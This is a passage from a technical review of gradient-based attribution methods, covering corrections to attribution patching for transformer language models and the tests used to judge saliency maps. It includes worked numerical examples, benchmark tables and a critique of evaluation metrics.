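One cause is saturation in the attention softmax. When only one key changes, the softmax weight on that token is a sigmoid of its dot product with the query, up to a shift. Suppose the shifted dot product is 6 on the first prompt, giving a weight of 0.998, and patching the key would lower the dot product to −2, giving a weight of 0.119. The weight would fall by 0.878. But the slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 0.0025 × 8, or 0.020, which is about 45 times too small.

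The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly, through the skip connections, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by only 10% gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the correct value.

AtP*, the corrected method, has a fix for each cause. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplies their change by the gradient with respect to them. In the sigmoid example this gives the full fall of 0.878, and only the effect of the layers after the softmax is still approximated. Doing this separately for every key would be slow, but changing one key leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to each other, so a single number per query and key describes the whole change.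 Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

GradDrop addresses cancellation by running the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1. If the cancelling component above is in the first layer of a five-layer model, and its indirect effect runs only through the third layer, blocking the first layer gives 0, blocking the third gives 1, and blocking each of the others gives 0.01. The result is 1.03/4, or about 0.26, which is too high, but the component now has a good chance of being checked.

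Kramár and colleagues tested the repairs on Pythia models (a public family from 2023) with up to 12 billion parameters. On the Barcelona prompt, recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components. GradDrop helped more with neurons, where it moved the worst false negatives far up the ranking. For three of these neurons, the ratios of direct effect to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The first two fit the cancellation explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, so perhaps two indirect effects cancelled each other.

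The gains are limited because false negatives were a small minority to begin with. The methods also differed less when the aim was to find only 90% of the most important components. Cancellation depends on the exact prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of GradDrop's benefit, though the method still needs extra computation. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both repairs for a single pair of prompts, only the softmax repair for attention components over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts.

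### A second-order correction

AtP* repairs two particular failures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for a correction that works whatever the cause. They extended the first-order estimate by one term of the Taylor expansion:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. The quadratic form δᵀHδ measures the curvature of the output in the direction of the patch. If the output is smooth enough, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size.

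They divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

A score near 0 means the gradient is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. If the estimate is 0.2 and the quadratic form is −0.3, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the corrected value is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05.

The vector Hδ can be computed without building the full matrix H. The first backward pass computes the gradient ∇M, and a second differentiates the scalar ∇M · δ to give Hδ. Including the forward pass, the calculation took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

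For large patches, one correction may not be enough. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, and computes a new gradient and a new quadratic term at the start of each. Its error bound falls in proportion to 1/K². In the saturated-attention example, where the weight falls by 0.878, the methods give these results:

| Method | Estimated change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.020 |
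| Second-order correction, one step | −0.098 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −0.920 |
| Softmax recomputed, as in AtP* | −0.878 |

The one-step correction barely helps, because the curvature is also tiny on the flat part of the sigmoid. The reliability score is about 4, which is high enough to signal a problem. With a ReLU, the score would give no warning, because the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. In the two-unit network from the start of the report, the score would be 0 at every input, including those next to a gate. The method suits transformers because softmax, GELU and SiLU are smooth.

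Correcting every component in the same two backward passes saves time, and Zhang and Wang describe this as the reason their method scales. But it can give the wrong estimate for a component's isolated effect, which needs a separate calculation for each component. Suppose the output is the product ab, with a = 2 and b = 3, and both would be patched to 0. Patching a alone lowers the output by 6, and the gradient estimate is exactly −6. A Hessian-vector product for both patches together includes the interaction between them, which would change the estimate for a to −3.

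### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component. For MLP neurons in three model families, they compared the second derivative of the model's output with that of the neuron's own activation function. The output's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's second derivative gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

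The 750% is weaker evidence than it looks. If the neuron's activation function is f and the rest of the network is G, the output is G(f(z)), and its second derivative is

G′(f(z)) f″(z) + G″(f(z)) f′(z)².

The local correction they describe, ½f″(z)δ², leaves out the factor G′, which measures how much the neuron affects the output. Without it, the correction has the wrong size for nearly every neuron, even if the activation function causes all the error.

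Their own measurements suggest that the activation function does cause most of the error for neurons. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same true effect as patching it just after. In Pythia-410M, however, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it. The later layers are identical in both cases, so the difference must come largely from the activation function. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to measure neurons after the activation function for this reason. An attention head's output has no such function at the point of the patch, so the claim about later layers holds there.

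### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang tested the method on models with up to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. In the names task, the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the facts task, it completes a factual statement. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

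| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

The best result for a large model was an 82% reduction in error on Llama-3.1-8B in the names task. The same method reduced that model's error by only 8% in the facts task. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Integrated gradients, computed separately for each head, was about as accurate as the five-step correction, but would have taken an estimated 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B.

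The facts results are odd because integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should both approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, yet on Gemma-2-2B they arrive at nearly the same error, 41%. Their errors also nearly match on two other models. Perhaps the output changes too abruptly for ten gradients to approximate it well. Or the measured "true" effect may differ slightly from the quantity that both methods approximate, in which case better gradients wouldn't close the gap. Zhang and Wang don't discuss this.

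The reliability score catches most large errors but also flags many components that don't have them. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had such an error. Zhang and Wang also report that correcting only the components that scored above 0.1 brought 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. But computing the score already requires the Hessian-vector product, so the one-step correction then takes no extra computation. Flagging saves work only if the next step needs more computation, as the five-step correction and activation patching do.

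### Measuring a few effects exactly

These errors can be corrected with less compute by measuring some of them and estimating the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. Its method, Guided-AP, runs activation patching on a small sample of components and adds the median error to every unchecked estimate. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, each unchecked estimate goes up by 0.03, and the size of the extreme error doesn't affect the correction. Guided-AP uses its remaining activation-patching runs to check the largest estimates.

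With 256 measurements in each 14,336-neuron layer of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time only to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, since using the median error of the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Adding one number to all the unchecked estimates doesn't change their order, so this version can make the sizes of the scores more accurate but can't find components that the gradient ranked too low. Recall of the ten most important neurons was nearly perfect with or without it. A second version learns a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts, so it can change the order. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in a facts task, but raised it by 52% for one model in the names task.

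### GIM and components that cover for each other

All these corrections are meant to estimate the effect of patching one component at a time. That effect can be the wrong thing to measure if another component takes over when the first one fails. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair among attention heads across the whole range of pretraining text, not only in specially built prompts.

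Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, identified a form of self-repair inside the softmax. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same value, 1, and ignores a third with the value 0. If one of the first two loses its attention, the softmax hands nearly all of it to the other, and the output stays close to 1. The derivative for the dot product aⱼ shows the same thing:

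∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ),

where sₖ is the attention weight on token k and gₖ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Tokens with the same value have the same g, so their differences vanish, and what remains is multiplied by the tiny weight on the third token.

Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass so that it estimates what would happen if several dot products changed together. It recomputes the softmax weights at a higher temperature, which means dividing the dot products by 2 before applying softmax. This makes the weights more even, and the third token counts for more. With dot products of 4, 4 and 0, putting the temperature-2 weights into the formula above gives these estimates for lowering the first one, or the first two, to 0:

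| | First dot product only | First two together |
|---|---|---|
| True change in the output | −0.009 | −0.324 |
| Gradient | −0.018 | −0.036 |
| GIM's softmax weights | −0.119 | −0.237 |

GIM comes much closer to the joint effect and is about 14 times too high for the single one. This helps to explain a conflict in the evidence. Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons, but their yardstick was the effect of patching one component. (In a smaller test in the same paper, GIM was the more accurate of the two.)

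GIM also holds the denominator constant in normalisation layers and halves the gradient at each product, as the previous section described for token attributions. Both steps contribute more than the new temperature change. Edin and colleagues tested token attributions on yes-or-no questions by removing the top-ranked tokens and measuring the damage to the prediction. For Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59. Without the temperature change it scored 0.53, without the constant denominator 0.37, and without the halving 0.09. On some other models, removing the temperature change improved the score.

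They acknowledge that the halving is crude. It is right for a component that feeds both the query and the key, but it makes the estimate half as large as it should be for one that feeds only the query. They also assume that every patch disturbs all the interacting dot products at once, which need not be true.

### RelP and EAP-GP

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced RelP in 2025. It keeps the formula of attribution patching but, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, replaces the gradient with propagation coefficients from LRP. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching, since only the backward pass changes.

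In the previous section's example, normalisation turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), and the output is the first number. This example shows the advantages and disadvantages of such a replacement. A relevance rule that treats the vector's length as constant gives the two inputs coefficients of 0.2 and 0.

| Patch | True change | Gradient × change | Coefficient × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number from 3 to 0 | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
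| Second number from 4 to 0 | 0.4 | 0.384 | 0 |

The rule is exact for the component that carries the signal, but it misses the component that only dilutes the signal, which the gradient estimates well. A relevance rule is therefore also an approximation, with different errors, and a researcher studying suppressing components could get worse results from it than from the gradient.

EAP-GP, another method from 2025, deals with saturation in edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Like integrated gradients, it collects gradients along a path between the two prompts. To avoid flat regions, it uses the difference between the gradients for the two prompts to choose each step, rather than following a straight line.

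### Learning the ranking instead

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the ranking of components directly. Each component has a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the top-ranked components preserve the model's answer as well as possible, however many are kept.

At each step, the method picks a random budget k between 1 and one less than the number of components. It adds a constant c to all the scores and applies a sigmoid, choosing c so that the resulting weights add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The method mixes each component's normal activation with its activation from the contrasting prompt, according to its weight. The model runs with these mixed activations, and backpropagation adjusts the scores. Since every weight rises with the budget,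 small circuits nest inside larger ones like Russian dolls, which gives the method its name.

Training still relies on gradients. The first update equals a centred form of gradient × change, computed in the partly patched model, and one step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a reweighted form of integrated gradients. But training continues, so if the scores leave out a component that matters, the loss stays high and later gradients can correct the mistake. Other components are also partly patched at each step, so two that can substitute for each other do not both appear unimportant.

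Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps the top-ranked part of a model and gives everything else the values it has on the contrasting prompt. It measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100%, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. The method averaged 5.6 on the secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On the public test set, Edin and colleagues had reported 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for a version of EAP with integrated gradients, 0.93 for plain EAP and 0.27 for a random ranking.

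A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the correct answer several times more strongly than the full model does, which is possible because they leave out the components that push against it. The training maximised the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. The result shows that the method is very good at finding components that push towards the answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether the whole model depends on them.

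Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and propose a second measure, compactness, which checks only whether the circuit still favours the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. By that measure, their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and came a close second for others. But their method needs a dataset and thousands of training steps (5,000 in their extended tests), and it returns one ranking per task, so it can't explain a single surprising answer.

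### What a wrong ranking does to a circuit

To choose a circuit, a researcher keeps the components ranked above some cutoff, and errors near that cutoff do the most damage. In the names task, L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from 0) has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among GPT-2's 144 attention heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would omit it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the one-step correction raised its estimated effect to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The corrected top 20 contained the same heads as the true top 20, whereas attribution patching got 19 of them right.

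Omitting even one important head from a circuit of 20 matters because a circuit is a claim about how information flows. Heads in later layers may use L4H11's output. If the circuit omits L4H11, those heads appear to have no source for their information, or the researcher credits another early head with supplying it. Checking the 20 chosen heads with activation patching would confirm that most of them matter but would not reveal that L4H11 is missing.

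Gradient errors are larger in other circuits. In a task where GPT-2 must continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the ten heads that attribution patching ranked highest included only 52% of the true top ten. The five-step correction raised this to 59%.

Measuring each connection's effect more accurately doesn't guarantee a better circuit. On the names task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, ranking connections by their exact isolated effects scored 1.21 on the benchmark. The five-step correction, which only approximates those effects, scored 1.76, and GIM scored 2.02. The benchmark tests a circuit by cutting many connections at once, and isolated effects omit what happens when connections are cut together. A claim that certain heads perform a task therefore requires those heads to be tested together, in addition to a good ranking.

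Kramár and colleagues offer a way to check the components outside the circuit without using gradients. They patch many random subsets of all the components, and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component that the ranking could have missed. If that limit is close to the effect of the weakest head in the circuit, little of importance is likely to be missing. If it is much higher, the researcher should take more samples or check further down the ranking before publishing the circuit.

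## How the fixes are tested and why the tests disagree

Pixels have no counterpart to activation patching, because a removed pixel has to be replaced with another colour, and the effect depends on the colour. Researchers therefore score saliency maps indirectly, and the scores often conflict. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares six methods on ResNet101. IDGI, a variant of integrated gradients, ranked first on insertion and last on overlap with the object, while SmoothGrad ranked last on insertion and second on overlap.

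### A clean map without a network

How a map looks cannot settle such conflicts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness, on the same photographs. Its output looked strikingly like the maps from several attribution methods. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, so its outline of a bird cannot explain why a classifier answered "bird".

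Viewers tend to trust such outlines because they already know where the bird is. A fix that only makes maps tidier could therefore please users, as the cleaner maps did in Bhusal and colleagues' study, but leave them misinformed.

### Randomising the weights

An edge detector always fails the parameter-randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, randomising its layers cumulatively from the output downwards and, in a second version, one at a time. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise its training images, and compared the saliency maps of these networks with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

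The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. This fits the later proofs that rules of this kind recover the image or converge to a rank-1 matrix.

Whether integrated gradients and gradient × input passed the test depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values in the maps. The bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply gradients by the image. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed fairly high when they compared absolute values, but dropped to about zero almost at once when they kept the signs.

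*Playing the network backward*, from May 2026, repeated the test with absolute values on 565 images. These are the average rank correlations between maps from the trained network and from a copy with random convolutional and linear layers:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 | – |
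| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.224 | – |
| Basic LRP | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |

The last three methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, and they kept clearly more of the original ranking than the first two on VGG-16 and the transformer. Sarpong and Commey list basic LRP among the methods that pass, yet it kept more of the ranking than any other method on VGG-16, so a pass needs a stated threshold. The copies were also not completely random, because the normalisation layers and the transformer's query, key and value projections kept their trained values.

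The result also depends on how similarity is measured. LIME and KernelSHAP cut the photograph into patches that follow its edges, then give each patch one score. On VGG-16, the rank correlation between the two KernelSHAP maps was 0.075, but a measure that compares the direction of local edges gave 0.868. The maps shared the outlines of the patches, which KernelSHAP had drawn before running the network.

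### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues object that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's computation unchanged. The lower layers respond to the image as before, so a channel with a large activation will probably still contribute strongly to the output.

Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and a random layer above gives each an independent weight from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The first channel makes the larger contribution, in absolute terms, with probability

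(2/π) arctan(10) ≈ 0.94.

A method that scores contributions should therefore rank the first channel higher in 94% of random networks. The gradient depends on the weights but not the activations, so it ranks the first channel higher half the time. The gradient then scores better on the test, although both methods have described the random network correctly.

Their other objection is that noise can improve a method's score. A method that returned fresh random numbers on every run would produce uncorrelated maps, which is the best possible result. The grain in a plain gradient map also lowers the correlation, so its good score may come partly from noise.

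These biases help explain why the randomisation test conflicts with the occlusion tests that favoured guided backpropagation and LRP over gradients. Binder and colleagues conclude that nobody should rank attribution methods by their randomisation scores. That seems right for the moderate correlations in the table, but it does not clear the z⁺ rule or guided backpropagation, because Sixt and colleagues showed their flaws by switching the class without changing any weights.

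Hedström and colleagues proposed two changes to the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024). One averages each map over several noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, so that noise in a map is not mistaken for sensitivity to the weights. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much the map's entropy, or disorder, rises, instead of comparing maps. The result then doesn't depend on the order in which layers are randomised or on the choice of similarity measure, but the entropy of a map that is already close to noise can rise only a little.

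*Playing the network backward* instead compares the calculations behind the maps. It treats a backward pass as a probability distribution over routes through the network and measures the distance between the distributions before and after randomisation. The distance rose steeply after one layer was randomised, even for methods whose maps kept much of their structure. Across images, the distance was almost uncorrelated with the change in the map (correlations were between −0.19 and 0.19). The information is therefore lost in the last step, where many different routes add up to similar pixel scores. The paper acknowledges that this finding does not make the unchanged map any more useful to someone debugging the network.

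### Removing pixels

Removal tests are attractive mainly because they involve the network's actual output. But a photograph with a thousand grey dots looks unlike anything in the training data. Suppose greying out a random fifth of the pixels lowers a class's probability from 0.90 to 0.50, and greying out the top-ranked fifth lowers it to 0.45. Most of the second drop comes from damaging the picture, and only the extra 0.05 is evidence for the ranking.

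ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tries to separate the two effects. It removes the top-ranked pixels from every training image, trains a new network on the result, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after random removal. Because the new network is trained on images with grey dots, the dots are no longer unfamiliar input. However, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the old network used. If the left and right ears identify a dog equally well and the old network uses only the left one, a correct map highlights the left ear. Removing that ear doesn't lower the new network's accuracy, since it can learn to use the right ear, so the correct map gets a poor score. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests, but one that few have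 the computing power to run, because every point on the curve requires another training run.

Insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the pixels. Four pixels with scores of 100, 2, 1 and 0 get the same result as four with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, although the first map shows one bright pixel and the second shows brightness falling in even steps. Noise that changes the brightness of pixels without changing their order therefore has no effect on the result. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses this to explain why its method was only slightly ahead on these tests but clearly ahead on localisation and stability. The explanation is plausible, but the same results would also arise if the method produced more even maps without getting any better at finding the pixels that matter.

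Scores that use the size of the attributions are also biased. To compute μFidelity, one replaces many random sets of pixels, adds up the attributions in each set, and correlates the totals with the drops in the output. Muzellec and colleagues found that μFidelity gives higher scores to maps with a lot of fine detail, even when the maps are random. Random maps contain no information about the network, so the difference in scores must come from the procedure.

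Infidelity, another such score, asks how well an attribution φ predicts the effect of a random change I to the input:

average of [I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

Lower is better. Sarpong and Commey give the attribution that minimises it for any distribution of changes. If I is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ at every pixel, their formula becomes

φ = −(1/σ²) × average of I f(x − I) = average of ∇f(x − I).

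The second step is a standard identity for Gaussian noise, and the result is exactly SmoothGrad with that σ. No other map can score better. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the best-scoring map becomes the plain gradient. If I is always the full step from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients gets the best possible score, zero, provided its final multiplication by that step is left out. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which map scores best.

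### Scoring a map by the object's outline

Localisation metrics avoid unnatural inputs, but they assume that the network based its decision on the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map highlights the water and scores badly, while a map that traces the boat scores well even though it hides the classifier's reliance on water.

Even when the assumption holds, scoring details can change which method ranks first. In *Playing the network backward*, KernelSHAP had the best pointing-game result on the vision transformer, 0.961. All the pixels in its top-ranked patch tie for first, and the game counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. When the researchers drew a single pixel from the patch instead, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

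Smoothing a finished map can also raise its localisation score. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) found that smoothing substantially improved the localisation of some methods. One reason is that neighbouring attributions with opposite signs cancel. Suppose four pixels on the object have attributions of 3, −1, 3 and −1, and four in the background have 2, −2, 2 and −2. The object has 6 of the 10 units of positive attribution, or 60%. Averaging each neighbouring pair changes every object pixel to 1 and every background pixel to 0, which raises the object's share to 100%.

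The smoothed map summarizes these regions fairly because the background's contributions cancel. But changing only the positive background pixels could still alter the output, and the map no longer shows that. Smoothing doesn't change the network, so the better score reflects a change in what the map shows.

The same paper proposes a test in which part of the correct answer is known. The inputs are grids of photographs, as in the grid version of the pointing game, but the test alters the network's connections so that only one tile can influence a given logit. Any attribution to the other tiles must be wrong. An exact gradient is automatically zero in those tiles, so the test mainly detects errors in other methods.

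A similar approach works for text. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which researchers plant a word that gives away the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. Unlike comparison with a human-drawn outline, this tests the map against the model's known behaviour rather than a person's expectations.

### Do larger networks give better-placed maps?

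*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared eleven ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. It used five attribution methods and two localisation scores. The largest network in a family was significantly the best in only 11 of 90 tests of the effect of size. Smaller networks did as well or better in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. The differences that did appear were mostly small.

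The most worrying result came from X-rays of collapsed lungs. The networks separated sick from healthy patients fairly well, with an AUC of up to 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the maps barely overlapped the areas doctors had marked. Cedro and Chlebus suggest the networks may rely on something outside those areas.

The raw scores exaggerate how badly the saliency maps did on the collapsed-lung images. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-ranked pixels as the marked area contains and measures the share that fall inside it. A random map therefore scores, on average, the share of the image that is marked. That is 0.014 for the collapsed lungs, where the results ranged from 0.009 to 0.033, and about 0.297 for the pets, where the best result was 0.458. The best lung maps did about 2.4 times as well as chance, and the best pet maps about 1.5 times.

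Their second score, dual-polarity precision, has a different weakness. It averages the share of positive attribution inside the marked area and the share of negative attribution outside it. If positive and negative scores mix evenly, and a fraction p of each lies inside, the result is

½[p + (1 − p)] = 0.5,

whatever p is. A grainy map that falls entirely on the lesion gets the same score as one scattered over the whole image. This probably explains why Cedro and Chlebus found values of almost exactly 0.5 for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP on all three datasets. The scores for these methods say little about where the attribution fell, or about the effect of network size.

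### Why a blank map is perfectly stable

Stability is the easiest property to obtain without explaining anything. A map that gives every pixel the same score never changes, so it is perfectly stable. It would also score 100% in the pointing game as *Playing the network backward* defines it, because all the pixels tie for first place and some of them lie on the object. In the same paper's randomisation test, a constant map counts as having a similarity of zero, which is the ideal value. (The paper leaves constant maps out when it marks the best results.)

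Stability scores also depend on the formula used. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 makes a method 1,000 times more stable by maximum sensitivity, but not by relative input stability, which corrects for the magnitude of the attributions. On ResNet101, SmoothGrad ranked third of six methods by maximum sensitivity and last by relative input stability, according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*.

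An unstable map can also be accurate, as it is near a gate in the two-unit network.

### SmoothGrad's two verdicts

SmoothGrad's results show the combined effect of these choices. In the May 2026 benchmark, *Playing the network backward*, SmoothGrad raised the plain gradient's pointing-game score on ResNet-50 from 0.556 to 0.789. In the November 2026 benchmark, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score of six methods on ResNet101, at 0.183, compared with 0.395 for integrated gradients.

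| Test | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May, ResNet-50** | | | |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.556 | 0.789 | 0.635 |
| Share of attribution on the object (higher is better) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.510 |
| Output while removing the top 20% of pixels (lower is better) | 5.91 | 5.17 | 5.83 |
| Largest relative change under noise (lower is better) | 1.448 | 0.735 | 1.203 |
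| **November, ResNet101** | | | |
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | – | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | – | 0.183 | 0.395 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | – | 0.514 | 0.388 |
| Relative input stability (lower is better) | – | 102.3 | 30.3 |

The two headline results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare SmoothGrad with different methods. The November benchmark does not include the plain gradient, so SmoothGrad might have improved on it there too. The results also measure different things, since the pointing game scores location and insertion scores the effect on the output. The benchmarks agree on location, where SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients in both.

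Results still conflict in tests that remove pixels in order of importance. SmoothGrad did better than integrated gradients in May but worse in November. The stability results also conflict.

The difference in noise level does not explain the disagreement. For ResNet-50, the May benchmark used noise of 15% of the pixel range, selected after trying three levels on 50 other images, while the November benchmark used 10%. The May benchmark also reports results at 10%, 0.773 in the pointing game and 5.19 on removal, which are almost the same as its results at 15%. Both benchmarks averaged 50 copies.

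The choice of network probably isn't the cause either. SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients on the May removal test for all three networks, including a ViT-Base vision transformer. In November it had the lowest insertion score on all six networks, including a ViT-Base. The trained weights may differ, but such a consistent reversal suggests that the scoring is the cause.

One difference in scoring is how the benchmarks treat the signs of attributions. The May benchmark takes absolute values before it ranks the pixels, while the November benchmark restores and removes pixels "in descending attribution order". If that order keeps the signs, pixels with large positive derivatives come first and those with large negative derivatives come last, although the network is highly sensitive to both. Insertion would then not restore the strongly negative pixels until the end. Integrated gradients should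 suffer less because it multiplies gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, so its signs give the direction of each pixel's contribution to the output.

This fits the earlier result that SmoothGrad's insertion score rose when squaring removed the signs of its gradients. Taking absolute values may also have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage in May, because this ranks strong evidence against a class alongside strong evidence for it.

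The benchmarks also track different outputs. The May tests track the logit, while the November tests track the model's confidence, which can stay near zero until much of the object has been restored. The May tests also cover only the first fifth of the pixels, while insertion and deletion cover the whole image. Rescoring the November maps with absolute values, and then with logits, would show how much each choice contributes to the disagreement. For now, the two results do not support a general claim that SmoothGrad makes maps more or less faithful.

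### Combining the checks

One test is not enough, because a fake map can pass it. A blank map is perfectly stable but does worse than any informative ranking on a deletion test. Fresh random noise passes the parameter-randomisation test but fails on stability. An edge detector often highlights the object and changes little when the image changes, but it gives the same outline for every class and every set of weights.

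Real artefacts are subtler than these fakes, and most need a check aimed at their cause:

| Artefact | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient that jumps between similar inputs | Change the image very slightly and recompute the map | The map changes while the logit hardly moves |
| Saturation | Replace a dark region with realistic content, alone and together with similar regions | The logit falls although the map showed nothing there |
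| Grid from pooling, strides or patches | Shift the photograph by one pixel | The pattern stays where it was |
| Detail that smoothing created or erased | Compare several noise levels with the plain gradient | A region is bright at only one level |
| Outline that ignores the class | Compute maps for two classes in one photograph | The maps are nearly identical |
| Component shared by all the logits | Subtract the average gradient across the classes | The bright region disappears |
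| Errors from normalisation and attention | Compare the sum of the attributions with the output | The totals differ by more than the biases explain |

None of these checks is conclusive. For example, a region can stay bright at every noise level because the network is sensitive to it, even if the network did not rely on it.

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item reporting checklist in July 2026 that would make such problems easier to trace. Three items cover what is being explained: the model and the exact output, the unit of attribution and any processing before display, and the baseline. Four cover the method: what counts as removing or perturbing a feature, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, and the number of samples with their random seeds. The last three are a randomisation test, at least one faithfulness score and one stability score, and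 the failure modes that could apply.

The first item would have shown that one benchmark used logits and the other used confidence. The second, whether the attributions are signed or absolute, would have settled the question of signs in the SmoothGrad dispute.

But the checklist requires a faithfulness score but not the settings used to compute it, such as the replacement colour or the share of pixels removed. A researcher could therefore follow it fully and still report only the settings that favour a new method. The checklist also has no separate item for comparing two classes in the same photograph, which takes just one more backward pass and exposes the misleading maps that look most convincing.
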